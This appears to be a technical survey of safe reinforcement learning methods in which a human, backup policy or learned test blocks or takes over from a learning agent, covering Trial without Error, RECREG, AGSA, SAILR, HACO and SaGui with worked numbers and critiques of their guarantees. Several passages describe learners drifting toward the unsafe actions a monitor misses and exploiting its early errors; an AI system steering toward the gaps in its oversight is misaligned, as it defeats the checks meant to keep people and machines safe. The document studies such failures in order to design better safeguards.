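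Even with a low miss rate, the test is likely to miss at least one unsafe proposal if there are enough of them. If it misses each one independently with probability 0.01, the chance that it catches all of 200 is $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. Catching all 200 with 99% probability would require a miss rate of about 0.00005, and confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 60,000 unsafe proposals without a miss. High overall accuracy doesn't show that the miss rate is low. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, a classifier that accepts everything is right 99.9% of the time but misses every unsafe proposal.

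### Why the misses are not independent

A trained network usually classifies the same input the same way, and its errors cluster in situations its data did not cover. In the extreme case, all 200 proposals are of one kind, and the test has a 99% chance of catching them all and a 1% chance of missing them all. The expected number of misses is still 2, but the chance of no misses is 99% instead of 13%.

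Reinforcement learning can make such clusters more dangerous. Suppose that 100 unsafe actions would earn the same high reward and the test blocks 99 of them. If every block brings a penalty, the learner gradually stops proposing those 99 but keeps proposing the hundredth. As it does, the share of unsafe proposals that the test misses rises from 1% to 100%.

A test that trains alongside the learner usually makes its worst errors early, when it has few failures to learn from and the learner proposes unsafe actions most often. Suppose 10% of proposals are unsafe in the first 1,000 steps and the test misses 20% of them, or 20 proposals. If 0.1% are unsafe over the next 100,000 steps and the test misses 1% of those, it misses only one more. A proof that the test eventually becomes accurate does not rule out the first 20 misses. A test that stops training before the learner takes over may instead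 become less accurate as the learner reaches new states.

### A blocker trained on human interventions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a test of this second kind. Their method has three phases:

1. A person watches the learner play a slowed-down Atari game for 4.5 hours. The person replaces every catastrophic action with a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty instead of the usual reward.
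2. A convolutional network, the Blocker, learns from these decisions which actions to block in which screen images.
3. The Blocker replaces the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. It never stops overseeing the learner.

The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. A low threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Designers can start with a very low threshold and raise it until the learner has enough freedom to learn the game.

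Saunders and colleagues had to define their own catastrophes, since nothing in an Atari game does real harm. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, the player must not die on the first level. The learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. With the method, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well.

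In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 5,000 to 100 deaths per million frames. Saunders and colleagues attribute the remaining deaths to more varied dangers and to the learner finding situations where the Blocker failed. The second cause is the selection effect described above.

The Pong Blocker also caught every catastrophe when it oversaw other learners, including a Double DQN agent and an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. This is good evidence that a classifier can handle new behaviour when the danger is simple, as in Pong, where it depends on little more than the position of one paddle.

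Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them worked less well. After the human phase, a comparison learner still received a large penalty for each catastrophe but was not blocked from causing one. Its catastrophe rate was low but did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. In Pong, this was due to catastrophic forgetting. The network gradually lost what it had learned about the forbidden zone, and the learner had to enter the zone again to relearn the penalty.

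The experiments covered only catastrophes that a correct action at the last moment can prevent. A car travelling too fast may need to brake long before the danger is visible, and learning when to do so from human interventions is much harder. Saunders and colleagues also estimated that their implementation would need years of human labour for some other Atari games.

A related method uses demonstrations for the replacement actions too. According to *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained a classifier to detect unsafe states. In those states, a policy learned from human demonstrations takes over, and its transitions go into the replay buffer of a Double DQN learner. SafeDAgger's doubt model is a similar classifier, but it predicts disagreement with the expert rather than unsafe states.

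### Safety critics and recovery policies

The Blocker learns to predict which actions a person would stop. A safety critic instead learns to estimate the probability of a later failure, so it can in principle detect danger many steps ahead, but its training data must include failures.

Conservative safety critics (2020–21) deliberately overestimate the risk and work without a separate expert. The learner draws an action from its policy and draws again if the estimated risk is too high. The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the policy's failure probability after each update is at most the designers' limit, plus allowances for sampling error and for the change in the policy, minus the critic's average overestimate.

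A critic that overestimates risk on average may still fail to rule out a dangerous action. Suppose the learner chooses a harmless action with probability 0.9 and a fatal one with probability 0.1, so its true risk is 0.1. If the critic estimates a risk of 0.2 for the harmless action and 0.1 for the fatal one, its average estimate is 0.19, which is above the true risk. But a test that accepts actions with estimated risks below 0.15 would reject the harmless action and accept the fatal one.

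Recovery RL (2020–21) first trains a safety critic on recorded transitions that include constraint violations. The learner then acts where the estimated risk is low, and a separate recovery policy, trained to reduce risk, acts elsewhere. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, point out that this method lacks explicit safety and convergence guarantees.

They also criticise what Recovery RL's critic measures, which is the risk of failure if the learner and the recovery policy continue to share control. Suppose that risk is 30%, while the recovery policy alone would fail with probability 1%. With a risk limit of 5%, Recovery RL takes control away from the learner, even though the learner could safely act once more and hand over at the next step.

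### RECREG's probabilistic safe sets

RECREG measures the risk of letting the learner act once and then leaving control to a backup policy for good. The backup policy is learned too, and its only aim is to avoid failure. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the probability of ever failing after action $a$ in state $s$ if the backup chooses every later action. The switching rule is

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^L_t & \text{if } \rho(s_t, a^L_t) < \epsilon_t,\\ \text{the backup's action} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

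For each action, the states that pass form a probabilistic safe set. The limits $\epsilon_t$ divide a risk budget $\epsilon$ among the steps, so that $\sum_t \epsilon_t \le \epsilon$. Dividing a 5% budget evenly among 100 steps gives 0.05% per step.

A failure can also be a forbidden sequence of events. In one experiment, a submarine has to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG adds a finite automaton, a small counter-like machine, to the state so that the rule can use the relevant history.

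Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

1. From every starting state, the backup's risk is below $\epsilon$.
2. The step limits add up to at most $\epsilon$.
3. The test evaluates $\rho$ correctly.

By the theorem, the mixed system fails with probability at most $\epsilon$ per episode under these conditions. The bound holds however bad the learner is, even if the backup is not the safest possible policy.

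However, the proof wrongly assumes that every step before the learner's last action adds at most $\epsilon_t$ to the risk. A step controlled by the backup can add more. Suppose that every action in the starting state causes a failure with probability 4.5%. This satisfies the first assumption for $\epsilon = 5\%$, and the learner fails the test, so the backup acts. In the other 99 states, the backup never causes a failure and the learner causes one with probability just under 0.05% per step, so the learner passes the test and acts. The total failure probability is about 9.1%.

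A correct bound follows from tracking the backup's risk of failure from the current state. On average, this risk stays the same when the backup acts, and it is below $\epsilon_t$ after the learner takes an accepted action. Its expected value can therefore rise by at most $\epsilon_t$ per step. The total failure probability is at most the sum of the backup's initial risk and the budget, and this sum is less than $2\epsilon$. Designers who want a limit of 5% can allow 2.5% for each part.

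Both bounds apply to a single episode, so the risk adds up over training. The proof also assumes a fixed backup policy, so changing the backup during an episode would invalidate earlier checks.

### Three ways to check the risk

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they obtain $\rho$. The exact mode uses the true transition probabilities, as shielding from a known model does, so its guarantee holds from the first step. The other two modes learn the test.

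The **model-based mode** estimates transition probabilities by counting. Theorem 2 gives a high-probability guarantee once the system has tried every action in every state about

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

times, apart from a constant. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\epsilon'$ is an allowance for error that must be below $\epsilon_t$, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the estimates are wrong. $H$ is the number of steps within which any excessive risk must show itself. For example, a car that has passed its last braking point will hit the wall within a limited time.

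With 100 states, 4 actions, $H = 10$ and $\epsilon' = \delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about a billion trials for each combination, including those with fatal actions. That many trials might be possible in a simulator, but not on a real machine. For the 100-step episode above, where $\epsilon_t$ is 0.0005, the formula would require more than 400 times as many.

The **model-free mode** trains a critic to estimate the risk over the next $H$ steps. By Theorem 3, the learned modes converge with probability 1, after which the switching rule satisfies the safety limit. The proof requires every action to occur infinitely often in every state, but a working test prevents this by stopping the system from trying fatal actions. The theorem also doesn't bound how long convergence takes or how many failures happen first.

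While the backup is still poor, the outcome depends on the accuracy of the test. Suppose the backup would fail 30% of the time from the starting state and the limit is 5%. An accurate test rejects any proposal that leaves the backup with too much risk. The backup then takes control and may fail, even if the learner would have driven more safely. Theorem 1 gives no guarantee here because its first assumption is false.

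If the test is also inaccurate, it can accept fatal actions. The convergence proof assumes that the backup's cost estimates start at zero, so every action looks safe until failures raise those estimates. If the test's estimates also start at zero, the learner controls every step at first.

These early errors can let a learner earn a high reward from an unsafe action, and it may keep proposing that action after the test has improved. RECREG limits this by giving every rejected action a target value of zero. The theorem requires non-negative rewards, so no safe action can be worth less. Recovery RL instead trains the learner as if its rejected proposal had produced the recovery policy's result, which can give a dangerous proposal a high value.

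### A gate trained on human feedback

A learned rule can also decide when to call a person. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan, 2025) presents AGSA, which addresses two weaknesses of existing tests. An uncertainty test may miss a danger zone after a few visits, because the learner is no longer uncertain there. A classifier trained on human interventions copies people's mistakes, including unnecessary takeovers near a hazard. In a simulated driving example, the uncertainty test gave a low probability of intervention when the car was pointing in a dangerous direction, while the classifier gave a high one on a safe stretch.

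AGSA's gating agent estimates the long-term value of calling the person and of leaving the learner in control, and picks the better option. After each call, the person says whether it was justified, takes control for a fixed number of steps, and says whether this stretch went better than the previous one. The gating agent learns from these answers. The learner gets a reward of $-1$ for the action just before a call and 0 for its other actions. It does not train on the person's actions, so it does not learn to copy clumsy driving.

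Xue and colleagues prove that the mixed system's return $J(\beta)$ satisfies

$$J(\beta) \ge \max\left\{J(\pi_E), J(\pi_L)\right\} - \frac{2\epsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error of the reward model learned from the person's preferences. They note that the same approach covers safety if violations count as negative rewards.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error $\epsilon_r$ of 0.01 allows a loss of 200, although the return cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. To limit the loss to 1, the error would have to stay below 0.00005 everywhere. Preferences between stretches of equal length cannot ensure this, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged but can make $\epsilon_r$ large. The theorem also covers only a gating agent trained on preferences, whereas AGSA also uses answers about whether each call was justified.

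Xue and colleagues report that training was safer than with earlier human-takeover methods in simulated driving and walking. But AGSA does not require anyone to watch between the agent's calls for help, so a failure to call may go unnoticed. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an intervention agent learns when to take over, what to do and when to return control, but a person remains available to override the system if it misses a needed intervention.

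### A regret bound for the moment of handover

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, prove a bound for a handover rule that needs no examples of failure. They study a policy that imitates an expert in one environment and then has to act in another. A car might have learned on dry roads and now face snow. The method needs two kinds of data:

- demonstrations with states and actions from the original environment
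- recordings of the same expert in the new environment, with states only, such as dashcam videos without steering commands

The algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts with a finite class of candidate policies. In the simplest version, the expert and all candidates are deterministic:

1. It keeps every candidate that reproduces all the demonstrated actions and chooses one as the learner.
2. It uses the new recordings to select a small group of other candidates, called validators, that tend to reveal disagreements early.
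3. The learner acts until any validator would choose a different action. Then it stops, and the expert can take over.

The expert's policy is among the candidates that remain after the first step. If the validators represent the remaining candidates well, at least one will usually disagree with the learner before the learner departs from what the expert would do. In the snow example, all the candidates brake at the same point on dry roads, but one brakes earlier in snow, and this disagreement triggers the handover.

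For policies that choose actions at random, the algorithm adds up the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of disagreement, over the steps. If the squared distance to one validator is 0.05 at every step and the limit is 2, the learner hands over at step 41.

Goel and colleagues measure regret as the expected cost of the whole episode, including the expert's part, minus the expected cost if the expert had acted throughout. This matters for safety because the regret includes any damage that the expert can no longer prevent after the handover. The regret bound goes to zero slowly as both datasets grow. Its slowest terms shrink with the fifth root of the number of demonstrations and the fourth root of the number of new recordings, so halving them takes 32 times as many demonstrations and 16 times as many recordings. When the expert's results vary little, other terms dominate, and these factors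 fall to 8 and 4.

For deterministic policies, the theorem gives explicit constants, but its bound includes only costs incurred before the learner stops. With about 22,000 candidates, 42,000 recordings of each kind and suitable settings, it guarantees with 95% confidence that the learner stops early in at most 6.7% of runs in the original environment, and that its extra cost in the new environment is at most 28% of the largest possible episode cost.

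Like the regret bound for emergency stops, this bound does not rule out failures. It also covers only a fixed learner, so it would not apply if the learner kept training with the same validators.

Goel and colleagues have no efficient algorithm for random policies, so they used a simpler method to select validators in their experiment. In a simulated lunar lander task, the learner trained on 30 demonstrations without wind and had 30 state-only recordings with wind. Over 20 trials with three validators and a limit of 2, handovers were rare without wind and much more common with it. As the limit rose and handovers became rarer, the cost in wind approached that of the learner acting alone.

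### The case for learned rules

A learned rule can work where nobody can write a strict one. Simplex needs measured state variables and a model, while the Blocker needed only screen images and 4.5 hours of human decisions. A learned rule can also allow more exploration when a strict condition is too cautious, as with the car whose brakes are stronger than the engineers assumed.

Goodall and Belardinelli also tested RECREG with camera images, where it learned a model of the environment and simulated 512 possible futures before each action. The table compares it with DreamerV3, the same kind of learner without a safety test, on three simulated navigation tasks. Each cell gives the return and the rate of safety violations over five seeds.

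| Task | DreamerV3 | RECREG |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, first level | 22.2 / 0.056 | 17.3 / 0.005 |
| Point robot, second level | 20.6 / 0.188 | 7.9 / 0.021 |
| Car, first level | 17.4 / 0.084 | 7.6 / 0.004 |

The learned test reduced violations by 89% to 96% without a hand-built model, but the return fell by 22% to 62%. The theoretical guarantee does not apply here. The researchers allowed a risk of 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 10 over an episode of 1,000 steps.

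### Strict and learned tests on the same tasks

EGPO's comparison with a hand-written distance rule does not show whether strict or learned rules are better, because both of its rules were fixed before training. RECREG's results on small tasks with finitely many states compare them more directly. Its exact mode applies a strict condition using a perfect model, while its other two modes learn their tests. Each table cell gives the average return and the share of safe episodes. Goodall and Belardinelli label the last column "RECREG", which by elimination must be the model-free mode.

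| Task | Required safety | Exact | Model-based | Model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | $-21.4$ / 0.951 | $-22.9$ / 0.985 | $-21.7$ / 0.961 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.000 | 1.00 / 0.998 | 1.00 / 0.998 |
| Colour bomb grid, third rule | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 23.2 / 0.996 | 26.5 / 0.979 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.997 | 0.06 / 0.984 | 0.91 / 0.894 |

The learned tests did about as well as the exact one on the first two tasks. On Mini Pacman, the model-based mode was fairly safe but got almost no return, while the model-free mode got a good return but failed in about one episode in ten. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such shortfalls mainly to larger state spaces, where estimation and exploration are harder. On every task, the return with the exact test was similar to or higher than the return with the learned ones, so these results give no evidence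 that a learned rule allows more useful exploration when the model is perfect.

The comparison favours the exact mode, which uses a perfect model that real machines rarely have. It also understates the danger of learning the test, because the figures for the learned modes come from the last 100 episodes of training, after most of the early errors. The exact mode's figures come from separate runs.

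## Is the learner safe once the expert is gone?

Most of the guarantees and violation counts so far apply to a system whose switching rule is still in place, not to the finished learner acting alone. When *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* compared methods on three simulated navigation tasks, EGPO's combined system stayed safe throughout training, but the learners it produced were not safe when tested without their expert.

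A learner can be unsafe on its own even if its training run was safe. The buffer lacks the outcomes of actions the expert blocked, and the critic may estimate the value of the learner and expert acting together rather than the learner acting alone. These are also the reasons a learner may provoke takeovers. How serious the problems are depends largely on what the algorithm stores when the expert takes over.

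### What to store at a takeover

Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays in its lane. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever is worth 10. Near the edge of the road, the learner proposes steering right. That would take the car off the road and end the episode with no further reward, so the action's true value is 0. The expert steers left instead, earns nothing on that step and returns the car to the lane, so the one-step target is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

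If the critic's estimates are 7 for right and 4 for left, and the learning rate is 0.5, a single update gives these values:

| What the buffer stores | Right (proposed) | Left (executed) | Learner's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 4 | Right |
| The executed action | 7 | 6.5 | Right |
| The proposed action with the expert's result | 8 | 4 | Right |
| The proposed action with a reward of $-1$ and no next state | 3 | 4 | Left |
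| The executed action and the penalised proposal | 3 | 6.5 | Left |

In the third row, the learner gets credit for the expert's success. Repeated updates would raise the value of driving off the road to 9, and the error would become apparent only after the expert was gone. Recovery RL labels its data as in the third row.

Storing only the executed action is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will be safe without the expert. A second takeover would raise the estimated value of left to 7.75, above that of right. But if the estimate for right had started at 9.5, the estimate for left could never exceed it, because the true value of left is 9. The expert would block right every time, so no new data would correct the error.

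A penalty on the learner's proposed action solves this problem without anyone having to leave the road. However, the penalised entry records the expert's objection, not what the environment would have done, so if the expert takes over unnecessarily, the learner learns to avoid a harmless action. Storing the penalty alone also discards the expert's example of how to recover, which is why the last row has the widest gap in the right direction.

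Targets that add up several rewards can still give the learner undeserved credit. Suppose the learner drifted towards the edge one step earlier and earned a reward of 1. A two-step target for the drift is $1 + 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 9.1$, because it includes the expert's rescue. Without the expert, the learner would have earned 1 and then left the road. Ending the recorded episode at the takeover keeps the rescue out of the target.

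### SAILR's advantage test

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, penalise the proposal and end the recorded episode, and they prove a guarantee for the learner acting alone. Their method, SAILR, has a backup policy $\mu$ as its expert. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated discounted probability of failure if the system takes action $a$ and the backup chooses every later action. Let $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ be the same probability if the backup acts immediately. The backup takes over if

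$$\bar Q(s, a^L) - \bar Q(s, \mu) > \eta.$$

Suppose $\eta = 0.05$, the backup's risk is 0.02, and the learner's action would raise it to 0.10. The difference of 0.08 exceeds $\eta$, so the backup acts. In a state where the backup would probably fail anyway, with a risk of 0.90, the learner may take an action with a risk of 0.92, because the difference is only 0.02. A limit on the risk itself would give control to a backup that can hardly help. The backup therefore only has to be safe from the starting states, whereas EGPO's theorem assumes a safe expert in every state.

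During training, the discounted failure probability is at most

$$\bar Q(s_0, \mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma + \eta,\; 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma},$$

averaged over the starting states $s_0$. Here $\sigma$ is the most by which an estimate can fall short of the risk implied by the estimates one step later. If $\gamma = 0.99$, a combined allowance $\sigma + \eta$ of 0.0001 adds 0.01 to the backup's risk. The $\eta$ of 0.05 in the example would add 5, which makes the bound useless. Errors of up to 0.001 in otherwise valid estimates can add about 0.2. Discounting also makes distant failures count for less: one that happens after 200 steps counts as only 0.13 of a failure.

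### The guarantee without interventions

SAILR's learner trains on an altered version of the task:

1. The learner acts until the test rejects one of its proposals.
2. The algorithm records the rejected proposal with a reward of $-1$ and a final state from which no reward follows.
3. The backup brings the real system to safety, but these steps do not enter the learner's record.

Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these records. Because the task's own rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner that always chooses permitted actions earns at least 0 from any point on, which is better than $-1$. The best policy for the altered task therefore never fails the test, provided every state has a permitted action. SAILR's test guarantees such an action when $\eta \ge 0$ and the backup chooses from the same set of actions as the learner, since the action with the lowest estimated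 risk always passes.

If some states have no permitted action, the learner may accept the penalty. Suppose a dead end gives a reward of 1 per step for five steps, and then the test rejects every action. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted reward is about 4.1 and the discounted penalty is 0.6, so the learner does better in the dead end than on a safe route with no reward. After training, no one intervenes when it reaches the point where every action is unsafe by the test.

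Now suppose the trained policy's return in the altered task is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. Theorem 1 states that its discounted failure probability without the backup is at most

$$\bar Q(s_0, \mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma + \eta,\; 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon.$$

The first two terms are the training bound. The last term follows because the learner could gain at least 1 by replacing each rejected proposal with permitted actions, but it has at most $\epsilon$ left to gain. The discounted probability that it would trigger the test is therefore at most $\epsilon$. In runs where it would not trigger the test, it behaves exactly as it would with the backup present.

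The bound is hard to use because $\epsilon$ is a shortfall in return, and return can reach 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy within 1% of the maximum could have $\epsilon = 1$, and the bound would then allow it to fail every time. Limiting the extra risk to 0.01 requires $\epsilon = 0.01$, a ten-thousandth of the maximum return. Engineers usually can't measure $\epsilon$ either, because they don't know the best possible return.

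In theory, a larger penalty would help, since the general form of the theorem divides $\epsilon$ by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 100, an $\epsilon$ of 1 adds only 0.01. But large penalties can make learning harder and so increase $\epsilon$.

The theorem also bounds how much reward the learner loses by being cautious. The learner's return is at most $2P/(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$ below that of any other policy, where $P$ is the discounted probability that the other policy would trigger the test. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a best policy that has $P = 0.05$, the first term is 10.

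### What SAILR's experiments showed

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, so the experiments do not show how well SAILR's records work in a replay buffer. In one task, a point robot earned reward for moving fast around a circle but had to stay inside a smaller region, and the backup policy braked the robot. The researchers estimated risk with a trained network, an accurate model or a biased model. Compared with the constrained learning methods they tested, all three versions had fewer violations during training, produced learners that were safer after training, and earned higher returns.

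In the second task, a simulated running cheetah had to keep one link of its body within a range of heights. One version of SAILR predicted the link's height after the proposed action and intervened if that height was outside a slightly narrower range. This version had no violations in training, but the finished learner was consistently unsafe on its own. Wagener and colleagues suspect that some states had no permitted action, as in the dead end above. Versions that planned several steps ahead had few violations in training, even with a biased model, and produced learners that were consistently safe on their own.

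Both kinds of rule protected the robot during training, but the learner picked up how to avoid danger only from the kind with the longer lookahead. Ranking these rules by whether they had a perfect training record therefore gave the wrong order.

### Learning from a person's takeovers without a reward

In Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), Li and colleagues store both the person's action and the learner's rejected proposal. The learner receives no reward from the environment. Its critic instead learns a proxy value, which represents the person's preferences, by minimising

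$$\left(Q(s,a) - \gamma\, Q'(s', a')\right)^2 + b\left[Q(s,a^L) - Q(s,a^E)\right],$$

apart from an entropy bonus. Here $a$ is the executed action, $a'$ is the learner's action in the next state, and $b$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The second term works like EGPO's CQL term, and the first passes the resulting preferences back to earlier states.

As with EGPO, the learner also pays a penalty for provoking takeovers. The person therefore withdraws gradually, by having less reason to intervene.

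The second term keeps lowering the rejected action's value without limit, and the squared term does not prevent this because the action was never executed. Proxy value propagation, which Peng, Mo and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses fixed targets of 1 for the person's action and $-1$ for the rejected proposal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a step that leads to an action worth 1 has a target of 0.99, so the labels also spread to steps that the learner controlled.

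Li and colleagues trained HACO in MetaDrive for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and a person controlled about 8,300 of those steps. The table gives HACO's results in 50 new scenes with no person to take over. IWR is an imitation method that gives extra weight to data from takeovers.

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
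| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SAC with a collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 0.73 | 82% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 4% |
| Person driving alone | None | None | 0.16 | 98% |

HACO matched SAC with about 3% of the steps and 1% of the training collisions, but its finished learner had about five times as many collisions per episode as the human expert. HG-DAgger's training was almost as safe as HACO's, but its learner completed only 4% of the test drives. HACO's figures come from three runs, and those for the other two takeover methods come from one run each.

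HACO's collision rate also barely fell, if at all, when the learner drove alone. It had about one collision per 1,000 steps in training. In testing it had 0.79 collisions per episode, and episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so the rate was at least 0.79 per 1,000 steps. The learner was therefore about as safe during training, with a person ready to intervene, as it was alone after training.

How the person intervenes also affects the result. In a single run where the person took over less often but for longer, the success rate was only 40%. The learner also picked up the person's habit of slowing down in risky situations and tended to drive slowly and yield often at intersections.

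In CARLA, another driving simulator, HACO trained on camera-like images for 8,000 steps. In an unfamiliar town, it completed 35% of its drives, the same as PPO after 500,000 steps, and had far fewer safety violations than PPO (11.8 compared with 80.8). This data efficiency is impressive, but the car still needs its supervisor because it failed to complete about two-thirds of its drives.

### A guide that takes over after the first cost

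SaGui, a 2023 method for guided safe exploration, uses a trained policy as the guide instead of a person. The guide learns in a simulator that reports unsafe events but gives no reward for the later task. It receives a bonus for moving, so it learns to explore without causing too many unsafe events.

In the new task, the learner starts every episode. Once a step incurs a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. This rule does not prevent the first unsafe event, so SaGui's safety claim is only that the expected cost stays below a set limit. The method would not suit a task where a single unsafe event is a disaster.

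The algorithm stores executed actions in two buffers and draws 75% of its samples from the learner's and 25% from the guide's. It weights each transition from the guide by

$$\frac{\pi_L(a \mid s)}{\pi_E(a \mid s)},$$

limited to between 0.1 and 2. If the guide gives its action a density of 1 and the learner gives it 0.3, the weight is 0.3. This makes training more stable, but it also reduces the influence of exactly those rescues that the learner would not have attempted.

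SaGui compensates for this with a second mechanism, which adds $\beta \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ to the learner's reward. The weight $\beta$ rises when the learner's expected cost exceeds the limit and falls when the learner is safe. An action with a density of 0.01 under the guide's policy lowers the reward by 2.3 when $\beta = 0.5$ but by only 0.23 when $\beta = 0.05$. As the learner improves, the guide therefore takes over less often and has less influence on the reward.

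*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* reports tests of the learner alone, with 100 episodes after each training epoch and ten random seeds. SaGui was the only method to produce a safe and successful learner in all three tasks. The comparison with EGPO suggests that the extra imitation reward helps, but the two methods differ in other ways, and EGPO was designed to limit danger at each step rather than total cost.

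An ablation on the simplest task compared data collected by the guide with data collected by the learner. When the guide collected everything, training was safe, but the learner did not become both safe and successful. When the learner collected everything, it eventually became safe but broke the limit early in training. The learner therefore learned to manage alone from its own data, while having the guide collect data kept the system safe during training.

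A fixed schedule for withdrawing the guide worked less well. It gave the guide most of the control at first and steadily reduced its share, regardless of how well the learner had performed. In the two harder tasks, this failed to keep training safe and produced worse learners, probably because the learner had collected too little of its own data before it needed that data.

### Safety-regulated transfer

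Huang and colleagues use a similar design for changing lanes on a simulated motorway. Their teacher takes over for the rest of the episode when the cost of driving too close to another vehicle exceeds a limit $\tau$. After each epoch, the algorithm updates the limit by

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \kappa\,(r^* - \hat r),$$

and keeps it between 0 and a maximum. Here $\hat r$ is the recent share of steps that the teacher controlled, and $r^*$ is a reference value. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $r^* = 0.05$, a recent share of 1% raises the limit by 0.02, while a share of 25% lowers it by 0.10.

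This rule is set to maintain a certain amount of help, not a certain level of safety. When the learner improves and needs the teacher on fewer than 5% of steps, the limit rises until takeovers become more common again or the limit reaches its maximum. A distance that triggered a takeover early in training may therefore be allowed later. As the teacher controls fewer steps, its share of each training batch also falls.

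After 500,000 training steps, Huang and colleagues compared the teacher, the untrained learner and the final learner as separate policies in medium traffic.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Share of episodes with a crash | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 30.4 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.8 m/s |
| Untrained learner | 16.3 | 1.96 | 75% | 20.3 m/s |
| Final learner | 47.3 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.8 m/s |

The final learner drove faster than its teacher, kept a better distance and crashed no more often. The crash rate rose to 6% with a fixed intervention setting instead of the adaptive limit, and to 5% without the weights on the teacher's data, which work as they do in SaGui.

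When the surrounding cars followed trajectories recorded on an American motorway, the learner did much worse, crashing in 9% of episodes. The other methods crashed in 10% to 39%. Some of these crashes may be artificial, because recorded cars cannot react to the learner as real drivers would. Even so, the crash rate in the training simulator was a poor guide to the risk in different traffic. Huang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the learner driving alone, since it bounds only the return of the teacher and learner together.

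### Remove the expert or keep it?

The learner sometimes has to work without the expert. A person cannot supervise every car indefinitely, and a planner may need more computing power than the finished machine has. An expert in a simulator may also use information that no real sensor provides, such as the position of every hidden vehicle. Removing a mediocre expert can improve performance, as it did in the agency-transfer experiments, although removing it earlier made the learner less reliable.

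If the expert is a control program that needs little compute and failures are serious, there is a strong case for keeping it. The proof for a strict switching condition depends on the fallback controller, so it no longer applies once engineers remove the controller, however long the learner has trained. Keeping the controller uses some computing time and loses some reward to unnecessary takeovers, but it protects the machine in conditions the learner never encountered, as long as the proof's assumptions hold there.

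This decision also affects what the buffer should contain. If the expert stays, it is correct to credit the learner's proposal with the expert's result, because the combined system will recover. In the road example, proposing to steer right is then worth 9. But the learner may learn to depend on rescue, and its value estimates become wrong if the expert is later removed or breaks down. A team that might later remove the expert should store the executed action and penalise the rejected one from the start.

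Engineers can estimate the risk of removing the expert while the expert is still supervising. A learner that has stopped training behaves the same with or without the expert until the first takeover. Without the expert, it can therefore fail only in episodes where the expert would have taken over or the supervised system would have failed. The share of supervised episodes with a takeover or a failure is an upper limit on how often the learner would fail alone.

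About 30,000 supervised test episodes without a takeover or failure would show with 95% confidence that this combined rate is below 0.01%, if conditions stay the same. If even that risk is too high, testing the learner is unlikely to justify removing a working fallback controller.
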